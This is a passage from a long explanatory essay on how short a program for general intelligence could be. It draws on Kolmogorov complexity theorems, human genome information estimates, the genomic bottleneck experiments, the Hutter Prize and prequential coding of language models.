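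The first theorem also depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If the score is instead the number of wrong guesses, the ideal predictor can do worse than a constant guess. It gets every bit wrong on a sequence where each bit is the opposite of its guess, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" gets half or more of the bits right.

### Can a program write a smarter one?

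Anton, who posts on Twitter as @atroyn, has argued from Kolmogorov complexity that recursive self-improvement is impossible. Recursive self-improvement means that a program writes a more intelligent successor, which writes a better one still, and so on. A forum post, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, quotes the argument and rejects it. In outline, Anton reasons as follows:

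1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly.
2. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity.
3. To improve itself, a program must therefore output a program more complex than itself.
4. No program can do that.

The last step is nearly right for a program that receives no data and no random numbers. Any successor it prints can be more complex than the program by at most a constant, because "run this program, then run what it prints" already describes the successor. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a simulated evolution with 10^44 organisms. However intricate the winning organism looks, it is no more complex than the simulation's code.

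The second step is mistaken because a more capable program can be shorter. One commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The second stores a starting position, a velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and better. Programs can also be complex because they contain megabytes of false data, or because their mistakes follow no pattern. Yudkowsky points out that a program can become more complex by taking in random bits without becoming any smarter.

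Some commenters defended Anton by assuming that the first program is the shortest one at its level of ability. A better program then could not be shorter, because it would also reach the first program's level. But it could be the same length, or longer by the constant that the fourth step allows. The assumption is also unrealistic, because the first self-improving program people write is unlikely to be the shortest possible.

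A program's capability also depends on its running time. The source code of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, differs by only a few characters between a version that has played one game and one that has played 10^20. But anyone who wants to play Go today would prefer the second version. A program could likewise improve itself by finding faster code for what it already does.

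The forum post also has a weak point. It replies that a short program can specify an ideal predictor, and adds in passing that the predictor would have to be approximated to be computable. As another commenter noticed, Legg's theorem applies to that approximation. If a ten-million-bit program writes its successor without any new data, the successor cannot learn every sequence of complexity much above ten million bits.

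That limit is real but seems to matter little in practice. Yudkowsky discusses a similar theorem about the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. A program that solves it for all programs up to a certain size must be about that size itself. He stresses that this is only an upper limit on what a program can do, and he would be astonished if a 500-state machine could solve the problem for all machines of up to 50 states. He also objects to inferring that a more complex program will be more capable. A high level of ability may require some minimum complexity, but a program can be that complex and still have very little ability.

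Anton is right about facts that a program cannot work out. A program with no outside input cannot determine how a hidden coin landed, and neither can any successor it writes. However, an AI system with cameras or an internet connection can collect such facts, and its successor can collect more of them or use them better.

### Lower bounds that nobody can prove

A working program gives an upper bound on the shortest length, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every program shorter than that bound. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, recalls a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They realised that years of failing to find a shorter program for printing the primes would not prove that none existed, and they could not sketch a proof.

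Chaitin proved a limit on every system of axioms whose theorems are all true and whose proofs a computer can check. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove, for any specific string, that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings have a complexity greater than L.

The argument is the same as the earlier one that no program can compute K, except that the search is through proofs. A program can go through all possible proofs in order until one shows that some string has a complexity above a chosen bound, then print that string. The program consists of the axioms, a proof checker, the search code and the bound, which takes few bits to write. If the first three take 20,000 bits, the axioms cannot prove that any string has a complexity much above 20,000 bits, because the program would then print a string too complex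 for a program of its length to print.

L is small for ordinary choices of axioms and language. Baez's *Surprises in Logic* (2016) reports Chaitin's result that, for a version of LISP, L is at most 2,359 bits more than the length of a program that encodes the axioms. Baez also asked a programmer, who guessed a few kilobytes for a reasonable modern language. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, as a rough maximum for most natural choices. Bédard uses 5,000 bits as an illustration for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

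Chaitin took L as a sign of how powerful a set of axioms is, but several logicians objected. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Panu Raatikainen's main objection was that L depends heavily on the reference machine, and that for any given axioms some machine makes L zero. His objection undermines Chaitin's interpretation of L, but the theorem still holds.

So nobody will ever prove from such axioms that a particular 400-gigabyte file of weights has no exact description of, say, 20 kilobytes, even though almost all files of that size have none. Baez says he would like to see a program of a few kilobytes that generates a video of the history of the universe from the Big Bang to intelligent life. He cannot prove that such a program exists, and he adds that nobody can prove it doesn't.

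The claim that a generally capable program must be long is different, because it concerns every program with certain abilities rather than one particular string. If running time does not matter, a program can run the search described earlier until it finds a program that passes a computable test for general capability. The shortest generally capable program is therefore at most slightly longer than the test, provided that some program passes it. So if the shortest such program is a gigabyte long even with unlimited running time, no adequate test can be much shorter than a gigabyte.

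Legg's theorem gives a lower bound for a whole class of programs, which is consistent with Chaitin's result. By a similar argument, Legg shows that once n passes a certain size, which he puts on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, nobody can prove that a specific program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Such a proof would also prove that the program's own complexity was about n or more. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

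If running time is limited, a lower bound on program length can in principle be proved by running every program shorter than n bits for the permitted number of steps and confirming that they all fail. Even for n = 1,000, though, there are far too many programs to run. General intelligence on a real computer may well need a long program, but the evidence will have to come from experience, such as what happens to the abilities of models as engineers make them smaller. Chaitin wrote in 1974 that computers could not see or use language as people do because "the programs would be too long". Computers now do both with very large programs, but this doesn't show how small those programs could have been.

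## What does the size of the human genome tell us?

Every human brain grows from a genome, the DNA that a child inherits from its parents. A newborn knows very little but can go on to learn almost anything that people do. If the genome contains the instructions for growing such a learner, the genome's length would be an upper bound on the learning-program length, with a person's years of experience as the training data.

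DNA is a long sequence of chemical units called base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the length of the human genome as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Recording the whole genome therefore takes 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes, which is one five-hundredth the size of a 400-gigabyte language model.

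The bound is probably very loose, because an organism's abilities have little to do with how much DNA it has. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) reports that the whisk fern, a simple plant, has about 77 times as much DNA as a human, and that the zebrafish has more than four times as much as the pufferfish. Smith takes such comparisons as evidence that about 98% of human DNA is "junk" with no function.

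### Kurzweil's estimates

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued for years that the useful part of the genome is small, though his figure has changed. He put it at 12 million bytes in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) and 23 million in *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge. By 2010 his figure was 50 million. According to a press report that the biologist PZ Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil assigned half of the 50 million bytes to the brain and converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code, at 25 bytes a line. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

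Kurzweil describes the reduction from 800 million bytes as lossless compression, meaning a computer could restore the original exactly. His example of redundancy is Alu, a short sequence repeated many times in our DNA. But Smith estimates that all the copies of Alu make up about 11% of the genome, so deleting every one would still leave about 710 megabytes. Getting down to 50 megabytes or less requires discarding DNA on the grounds that it does nothing. Smith does this openly and is left with about 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes. If a tenth of the genome mattered instead of a fiftieth, the figure would be 80 megabytes.

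### Smith's calculation

Smith looked for a tighter bound by following the information from DNA to an adult. Some stages hold an enormous amount, such as the brain's roughly 200 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), which each store at least one bit. Smith reasons that the raw count at every stage overstates how much information is necessary, so the smallest count gives the best upper bound.

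He finds that stage in what he calls the proteome, the network of chemical reactions among a cell's proteins and other molecules. Given the equations for this network and the contents of a fertilised egg, he argues, a computer could in principle work out the development of the whole body, including the brain. His simpler version of the count goes as follows:

1. There are about 23,000 proteins, one for each gene, and perhaps 10,000 other important chemicals, which makes 33,000 in all.
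2. The amount of each chemical depends directly on two others, apart from common ones such as water. Recording which two takes 0.66 million bits for the whole network.
3. Each chemical needs eight numbers for the strength of these and other influences. At 6 bits a number, that adds 1.58 million bits.
4. The starting amount of each chemical takes 5 bits, or 0.16 million bits in total.

The sum is 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. This estimate leaves out RNA, the molecules that carry copies of genes to the cell's protein-making machinery. Human cells cut these copies into pieces and splice some of the pieces together, and the pieces may or may not help regulate the cell. Smith's other estimate includes all the pieces, at 16.6 per gene, which brings the network to 414,800 kinds of molecule and 32.4 million bits, or about 4 megabytes.

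Smith's formula for step 2 uses logarithms to base 2, but his results match natural logarithms. Corrected to base 2, the totals are about 2.7 million and 37 million bits. The correction makes little difference because Smith allows for an error of a factor of three either way. His assumption that each chemical depends on only two others matters more, since raising that number to ten would roughly triple the smaller total. The equations also include only the amounts of chemicals, but a growing brain depends on where cells are, how they move and what they stick to.

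Humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA, so Smith then keeps only 2% of each total as the "blueprint" for human intelligence. This gives 6 kilobytes and 81 kilobytes, and he thinks either could be off by a factor of four.

Smith calls this an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of human intelligence, but it estimates only what someone would have to add to an ape's genome to get a human one. An ape can already see, move, remember and learn from experience, and the 6 or 81 kilobytes include none of the instructions for that. Smith acknowledges that the result depends on the starting animal. Starting from a mouse, whose genome he takes to be 70–90% similar to ours, would make the figures 5 to 15 times larger. For a programmer starting without an animal's genome, the relevant figures are the 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes from before the last step.

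The result is shaky even as an add-on length, because a 2% difference in DNA need not mean a 2% difference in the network. According to a press release that Smith quotes, only 29% of genes code for exactly the same protein in both species. Smith also counts the differences directly. The two genomes differ by about 40 million small changes. He keeps the 2% that would fall outside junk DNA and allows 10 bits for each, which gives 8 million bits. Halving that, because only some of the changes happened on the human side, leaves 4 million bits, and counting only changes in protein-coding regions leaves 2 million. These totals, 250 to 500 kilobytes, are well above 81 kilobytes, and Smith gets close to his earlier results only by applying the proteome argument again. Many of the changes probably don't affect intelligence, though.

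### Baum's estimate

The AI researcher Eric Baum made the estimate differently in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*, and Smith repeats his calculation with updated numbers. A typical protein is a chain of about 300 amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so writing out its sequence takes about 1,300 bits. For 23,341 genes, this comes to 30 million bits. Doubling that to allow for the DNA that regulates genes gives 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes.

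But many different sequences can do the same job. Baum cites an experiment in which about one in 10^11 random proteins could bind to ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. If one in 10^11 sequences works, the position of the first suitable one in a fixed list takes about 37 bits to write down. At 37 bits per protein, with the same doubling, the total is 1.7 million bits, or about 210 kilobytes. Baum's result was more than four times larger because of an arithmetic mistake, which Smith corrected.

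Smith calls this a dramatic extrapolation from a single experiment. The estimate is less sensitive to error than it looks, because it depends on the logarithm of the fraction of proteins that are suitable. If just one protein in 10^22 were suitable, the total would only double. However, the 37 bits are useful only to a reader who can test what billions of proteins do.

| Estimate | Size | What it describes |
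|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 800 MB | All human DNA, uncompressed |
| Kurzweil | 12–50 MB | The genome without its redundant parts |
| Smith | 0.3 or 4 MB | The network of chemical reactions in a human cell |
| Baum, corrected by Smith | 0.2 MB | The job each protein does |
| Smith, last step | 6 or 81 KB | The difference between a human and an ape |

Smith found his figures of 6 and 81 kilobytes "amazingly small" and compared them with the sizes of existing programs. GNU Chess, a fairly weak chess program, took 229 kilobytes in compressed form, and the chatbot ALICE took 1.8 megabytes. Two attempts at parts of intelligence fell between his figures. Hayek, a program by Baum and Igor Durdanovic in which simple agents learn by trading with each other, took 75 kilobytes. A file of grammatical principles meant to hold for all human languages, from a parser called PAPPI, took 22 kilobytes. Smith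 suggests that the theories behind these two may be roughly right. Their sizes are very weak evidence for that, because a program in his table for dividing polygons into triangles, at 16 kilobytes, also falls between his figures.

### Does the genome contain the brain's design?

Myers criticized Kurzweil's calculation in 2010. He argued that the genome contains only molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the brain's design, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells interact. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. Biologists learned what RHEB does from experiments on the other proteins it works with, and nobody could have inferred its function from its sequence.

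Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to understand the brain by reading DNA and was only estimating how much information the brain's design contains. He was right on this point. The rules of chess are short, even though nobody can tell from them how a difficult endgame will turn out. Myers's examples show that the genome is very hard to interpret, but they don't show that it is longer than 800 megabytes.

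Myers's more serious point is that the genome "is not the program; it's the data," and has no effect without a cell to act on it. The egg, the womb and the laws of physics together act as an interpreter for the genome, so the total program length should include their description, just as the total for a short C program should include a description of its compiler.

*The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that the interpreter would add little information, because the genome itself encodes much of the environment that interprets it, including the cell's basic chemistry and the machinery that reads genes. In this respect a cell resembles a compiler written in its own language. The source code describes the compiler fully, but compiling it requires a working copy. Parents also pass on epigenetic information, which lies outside the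 DNA sequence, but the comment points out that the known mechanisms for this take hundreds of times more genetic information to build than they can transmit.

The laws of physics that matter for chemistry take up a few pages. Physics could in theory add much more information, and some people have suggested that design information might be hidden in distant decimal places of the physical constants. But the random motion of molecules disturbs an embryo far more than a change in the hundredth decimal place would, and most embryos develop normally anyway.

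If running time does not matter, then, the genome does give a bound on program length. A program could contain the DNA, a description of the egg and its surroundings, and the laws of physics, and simulate everything. This would take far too long on a real computer. A newborn's brain has more than 10^25 atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^−15 seconds, so nine months would take more than 10^22 steps. Even at one operation per atom per step, the simulation would need roughly 10^47 operations. At 10^18 operations a second, it would run for more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe.

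A program that has to finish must replace the chemistry with faster rules. Nobody knows how long those rules would be, so the bound on the learning-program length does not strictly hold. The length could still be far below 800 megabytes, since software doesn't need instructions for growing a liver or keeping a neuron alive.

### What experience adds

Myers's second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), compares the genome to an Intel processor. Nobody would count the chip's transistors and conclude that all the software it runs must be equally simple. The comparison is good, but it supports Kurzweil as much as Myers, because programmers have to supply a computer's software, while a child acquires most of its own from ordinary surroundings. Knowledge that comes from outside after birth adds to the finished-system length but not to the learning-program length.

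The neurologist Steven Novella makes a related objection in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answers that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. Light, gravity and speech are available to almost every child, so they count as training data for a system that starts learning before it is fully built. The genome still sets a limit here too, but on the instructions for building a system that learns from this data, rather than on a finished brain that has yet to learn.

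Smith estimates that people retain about 5 bits per second from reading or listening. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would need about eight days to take in more information than his smaller estimate for the human proteome, and less than four months to exceed the larger one. Smith therefore agrees with Baum that culture supplies most of human intelligence. On this view, our genes provide the ability to build a culture and learn from it.

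An adult's memory is larger still. The psychologist Thomas Landauer found that people could guess 48% of the missing words in an unfamiliar passage and 63% if they had read it before. He estimated from such tests that a person stores about a billion bits in a lifetime. Smith corrects this to about 10 billion bits and adds that 10 trillion is conceivable, given the feats of one woman with an apparently photographic memory. That range, from 1.25 gigabytes to 1.25 terabytes, is the closest of these estimates to a finished-system length for a human.

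Repetition and chance also add detail to the brain. Kurzweil points out that the brain repeats similar modules of neurons up to billions of times (Steven Byrnes has since made a fuller argument from the uniformity of the cortex). Myers and Novella object that the copies have different connections, and that these differences matter. Some of the differences come from learning and others from chance. A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares the brain's detail to the video game Minecraft, where a particular world can be more complicated than the program that generates it. If any random variation would work equally well, a program can generate its own. The genome would have to specify only the differences that evolution selected one by one, and it doesn't have room for many of those.

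### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates that the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and specifying the target of each connection takes 37 bits. A full list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* does not have this bottleneck, because its genome holds about 200 million bits and a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes only about 90,000.

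The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that improves the rules over generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts the connections within one lifetime. He believes that most animal behaviour comes from the outer loop. Deer mice, for example, dig their own species' type of burrow even when raised by foster mothers of another species. If Zador is right, part of the genome is stored knowledge about the world. A program that only had to learn could be shorter, but it would need more data to make up for the missing knowledge.

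In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a small code can specify a working network. Their "genome" is a small neural network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They briefly trained the larger network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the larger network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

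| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score when rebuilt | Score after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photos in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network of 3.3 million weights still played the video game BeamRider very well after being rebuilt from a code of fewer than a thousand numbers, about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

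These ratios are partly due to redundancy in ordinary networks. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of performance. The tasks are also narrow, and the small codes mostly captured finished skills rather than a better ability to learn. Networks built from them performed better at first but then learned no faster than others. A code for recognising handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Transfer worked better between photos and pictures of house numbers, where the compressed code helped as much as the full set of weights.

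Later work has extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the code specifies probabilities for each connection instead of a fixed strength, as a real genome might. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used a small network to generate the connections between modules of 20 to 80 neurons. One task was to determine whether the last n digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to 40. When they trained the connections directly, the number of trained weights grew in proportion to task length and the square of module size. With the small network, the number stayed nearly constant as the task got longer. The generated networks with smaller modules also withstood random changes to their connections better than directly trained ones.

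Other researchers have grown networks from an artificial genome through simulated development. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring. The comparison is uncertain because it included only 65 competent random networks, and the random networks' weights followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks.

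An animal's brain also has to work while it is still growing. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (November 2026), Fehrman, Morra and Naumann evolved a single small network that generates the wiring of a simulated nervous system at any age. The simulated animals had to follow a moving pattern or swim towards a light. When the researchers optimised the wiring at only one age, it generally failed at others. Optimising it at three ages was often enough for good performance throughout development, including at ages not used in the optimisation. However, the researchers specified by hand when each neuron appears, where it sits and how quickly it responds, so the evolved network contains only part of the design.

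These experiments make it plausible that short wiring rules can replace a long list of connections without simulating any chemistry. They do not yet show how long the rules for a general learner would be, because none of the networks is close to being one.

### The search that found the genome

A short genome can still be very hard to find. Smith estimates that between 2.8 × 10^42 and 3.6 × 10^44 organisms have lived on Earth, not counting viruses, and cites his companion paper, *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, for the calculation. Most of them were microbes, which had no brains for evolution to improve. Palermo (2020) reports Baum's rough figure of 10^35 creatures for the evolutionary process that led to humans. Even if a computer could test an organism in a single operation, testing 10^44 of them at 10^18 operations a second would take 10^26 seconds, which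 is more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

Evolution was nevertheless far more efficient than blind search. If 10^44 organisms had each tried an independent random genome, we would expect them to find only something that occurs about once in 10^44 tries, or about 146 bits. Even the smallest estimate for a whole human, the corrected version of Baum's, is 1.7 million bits. Evolution got this far because it kept partial successes and built on them. The difficulty of finding a program therefore depends on both its length and whether useful intermediate steps lead to it.

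Engineers have some advantages over evolution. Because evolution by trial and error is slow, Shuvaev and colleagues optimised their small codes with gradient descent, which calculates how to change each number to reduce the error. Their method also passes what a network has learned back into its genome, which ordinary evolution cannot do. Engineers can also study existing brains. So 10^44 trials is not the minimum needed to find a generally capable program.

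But a small genome is no reason to expect that someone will find such a program soon. If Kurzweil's million lines of code are enough, the right program is one of about 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, so knowing its length barely narrows the search.

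## How much of a language model is program and how much is learned knowledge?

Inherited design is hard to separate from learned knowledge in animals, but it seems easy in a language model because the code and the weights are in different files. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) estimates that the code for running such a model is a few hundred lines, which is perhaps 20 kilobytes. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, so by this count less than one ten-millionth of the model is program.

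But the size of a file can be very different from the amount of information in it. The weights come from running another short program, the training code, on a large body of text. Researchers use methods from data compression to estimate how much information the weights contain.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next. A suitable code then stores that symbol in −log₂ p bits. This is the log loss that Ebtekar and colleagues use to score predictors, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

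Arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the ideal total for a whole message. It assigns each message a stretch of the number line between 0 and 1, and more probable messages get longer stretches. For example, if the predictor for a weather record gives sun a probability of 3/4 and rain 1/4 every day, each sunny day narrows the current stretch to its lower three-quarters, and each rainy day narrows it to its upper quarter.

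| Day | Weather | Probability | Remaining stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sun | 3/4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | sun | 3/4 | 0 to 0.5625 |
| 3 | rain | 1/4 | 0.421875 to 0.5625 |

Any number in the last stretch identifies the message. One such number is 0.4375, or 0.0111 in binary, which takes four bits to send. The receiver has the same predictor, divides the line in the same way, and, for each day, checks which part contains the number. The ideal length is −log₂(9/64), or about 2.8 bits. If the predictor had given rain a probability of 1/2 on the third day, the ideal length would have been exactly one bit shorter.

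Developers train language models to minimise this quantity, averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words). Predicting the next token and compressing the text are therefore the same objective, as Tommy He explains in *tufazip* (2026). Researchers usually report the result in bits per byte, where uncompressed text takes 8.

Hutter regards compression as a test of intelligence and has funded a contest on that basis, the Hutter Prize, since 2006. On the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter argues that compressing data requires finding regularities in it, as many scientists do. Wikipedia covers a large part of human knowledge, so in his view the best possible compressor of Wikipedia would have to understand that knowledge. File sizes are also much easier to compare than intelligence.

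Some evidence supports him. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. Tacconelli (2026) reports in *Nacrith* that this beat both gzip, a standard compression program, and cmix, one of the strongest specialised ones. A year later Huang and colleagues compared language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. Tommy He reports that the models that compressed outside text better also had higher average benchmark scores, and that the correlation was close.

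That correlation is between models of broadly the same kind. Other kinds of program can produce a smaller output without being more capable, and the winners of Hutter's contest are good examples.

### The Hutter Prize

Hutter's rules count the decompressor as well as the compressed file, since an entrant could otherwise put the whole of Wikipedia in the program. The contest first used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The 2006 baseline, by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, had a decompressor of 35,328 bytes and an archive of 18,289,559 bytes. Alexander Rhatushnyak's winning entry of 2017 had a decompressor of 42,448 bytes and an archive of 15,242,496 bytes, so the program was less than 0.3% of the total. Over those eleven years, the archive shrank by about three megabytes and the program grew by only about seven kilobytes.

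The 15-megabyte archive is only partly knowledge. The 42-kilobyte decompressor starts with little knowledge of English. It predicts what comes next, uses the archive to correct its prediction, and updates its statistics, which it keeps in about a gigabyte of memory. The archive therefore contains whatever the program could not predict. That includes knowledge, such as the date of a battle, and arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good words an author used.

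Since 2020 the contest has used enwik9, which is ten times as long. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024. As of June 2026, the contest's page listed no later award, and the next winner had to get below 109,685,197 bytes. In August, the co-organiser James Bowery reported in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (2026) that the rate of entries had increased thirtyfold, but he did not mention an award. One newer entry, *cmix-obias*, extends Orav and Knoll's program and adds a small network that its developers trained in advance. The network's weights take 23,002 bytes.

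*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) gives enough figures to separate the program from the compressed text in the record. The archive unpacks itself, so its 110,351,665 bytes include the decompressor. The compressed text takes 110,111,245 bytes, which leaves 240,420 for everything else. About 100,000 of those appear to be a compressed dictionary of 44,515 words. The code also contains hand-written rules for articles, conjunctions and other classes of word. Orav and Knoll used a separate neural network to put similar Wikipedia articles next to each other, and its weights do not count towards the total. So the program also contains a fair amount of knowledge that the programmers supplied.

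Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, ranks compressors on enwik9 without the prize's limits on hardware. His table, as of March 2026, shows how much can be gained from a longer program:

| Program | Decompressor, zipped | Compressed text | Time to decompress |
|---|---|---|---|
| lzw 0.2 | 671 bytes | 367.6 MB | 31 seconds |
| PX 1.0 | 3,054 bytes | 219.1 MB | 30 minutes |
| zpaq 6.42 | 4,760 bytes | 142.3 MB | 4 hours |
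| tensorflow-compress v4 | 55,283 bytes | 113.5 MB | 3 days |
| cmix v21 | 281,387 bytes | 108.0 MB | 7 days |
| nncp v3.2 | 628,955 bytes | 106.6 MB | 3 days |

Switching from lzw to zpaq adds about 4 kilobytes of program and saves 225 megabytes, while switching from zpaq to nncp adds more than 600 kilobytes and saves only another 36 megabytes. Very short code can evidently learn many of the regularities in text, given enough time. However, the 55 kilobytes of tensorflow-compress cannot include TensorFlow, the far larger software library it runs on.

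It is less clear which regularities these programs learn. In the lecture *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) points out that the winning entries often exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions. He says that nobody knows whether they are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting, and that someone could surely build a system that suits enwik9 and little else. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that guards against this by testing entries on hidden files. The contest also limits the decompressor to one megabyte. Some of the 117 valid entries were tested further, and several of these also did well on four large outside datasets.

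### Counting the weights

Tacconelli's compressor, Nacrith, starts with knowledge already learned. It uses SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights, together with simple word statistics that it updates as it reads. It compresses enwik8 to 11,737,280 bytes, or 11.7% of the original, which is 3.5 megabytes smaller than Rhatushnyak's archive. But decompression also requires about 500 megabytes of weights, which Tacconelli leaves out of the total. Including them would make the result about five times as large as the uncompressed file. The same objection applies to Chinchilla, whose weights take 140 gigabytes.

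Leaving out the weights makes sense if the receiver already has the model and wants to exchange many files. The 11.7 megabytes are then the length needed in addition to the model.

Greene did the calculation both ways for the Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. He used a megabyte of news articles published in 2026, after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them.

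| Compressor | Bits per byte, weights free | Bits per byte, weights counted |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 112,001 |

The larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones but scored much worse when their weights were counted. They also predicted James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* better, but even Qwen3-14B needed about three times as many bits per byte for it as for the news, because Joyce wrote much of the book in a language he invented.

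The weights add a fixed amount to the compressed size, so they matter less as the amount of text grows. Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million weights at 8 bits each, or 4.8 billion bits, and it saves about 1.67 bits per byte of text compared with zstd. Its total size, including weights, would therefore match zstd's after about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text. By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B would need about 60 gigabytes to beat zstd and more than 500 gigabytes to beat Qwen3-0.6B.

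*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, extends this to larger models. If a model is a terabyte larger and saves another 0.01 bits per byte, it must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings make up for its added size. The essay accepts that penalising size is an elegant way to prevent cheating, but argues that it excludes the very large models with which AI has made most of its progress. It suggests scoring models on edits made to Wikipedia after the models are submitted. The models could not have memorised those edits, so the penalty would be unnecessary.

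I think the essay is right about measuring capability. Orav and Knoll's program easily beats any large language model under the prize's rules, but it could not hold a conversation about the encyclopedia it has compressed. For measuring length, however, counting the weights is appropriate whenever the receiver lacks them. The rules leave open whether sending all the weights is the shortest way to supply them.

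### Sending the training code instead

It often isn't, because the receiver can train the model too. Greene describes a method called prequential coding, which goes back to work by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen in 1984. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied it to deep neural networks in 2018. It works as follows:

1. The sender transmits the training code, including a random seed that fixes the starting weights. Sender and receiver now have identical untrained models.
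2. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the model's predictions. These are poor, so the piece takes many bits.
3. The receiver decodes the piece with the same predictions.
4. Both train their models on that piece in exactly the same way, so the weights remain identical.
5. They repeat the last three steps for each new piece, which takes fewer bits as the model improves.

If c is the length of the code and θ_(t−1) are the weights after t − 1 pieces, the total is

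L = c + Σ −log₂ p(x_t | earlier data, θ_(t−1)).

The sum is the area under the training curve, which plots the model's loss on each new piece of data. The sum does not include the number of weights.

Tommy He's tufazip is a working example. It compresses enwik9, a gigabyte of text, with a transformer whose 163 million weights would take 326 megabytes at 16 bits each. The complete result, including the decoder, is 105,388,353 bytes, from which the receiver rebuilds both the text and the weights. He trained a smaller model beforehand, compressed it to 4.33 megabytes, and copied its two layers into the twelve layers of the full model, which then learn separately. Those 4.33 megabytes count towards the total, so including them helps only if they save more than that elsewhere.

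In September 2026 tufazip took second place on Mahoney's benchmark. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November a dozen programs could beat it, and that all of them combine neural networks with other methods.

The saving can be much larger for a large model. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a model with 400 gigabytes of weights trains once on 10 trillion tokens, or about 40 terabytes of text. Suppose also that the finished model needs 2 bits per token, and that the average over the whole run, including the bad early predictions, is 2.1 bits.

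| Method | Weights | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the finished model, then the text | 0.4 TB | 2.5 TB | 2.9 TB |
| Send the training code, then the text | none | 2.6 TB | 2.6 TB |

Starting with an untrained model adds 0.1 bits per token, which comes to 125 gigabytes over the run, less than a third of the size of the weights. A model with ten times as many weights would have an even shorter total if it learned faster from the same text. The AI researcher Jack Rae made this argument in a 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*, and concluded that large language models are excellent compressors despite their size.

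The data still has to be supplied, and it makes up nearly all of the 2.6 terabytes in the example. The add-on length of the weights is measured in kilobytes only for a receiver who already has the text.

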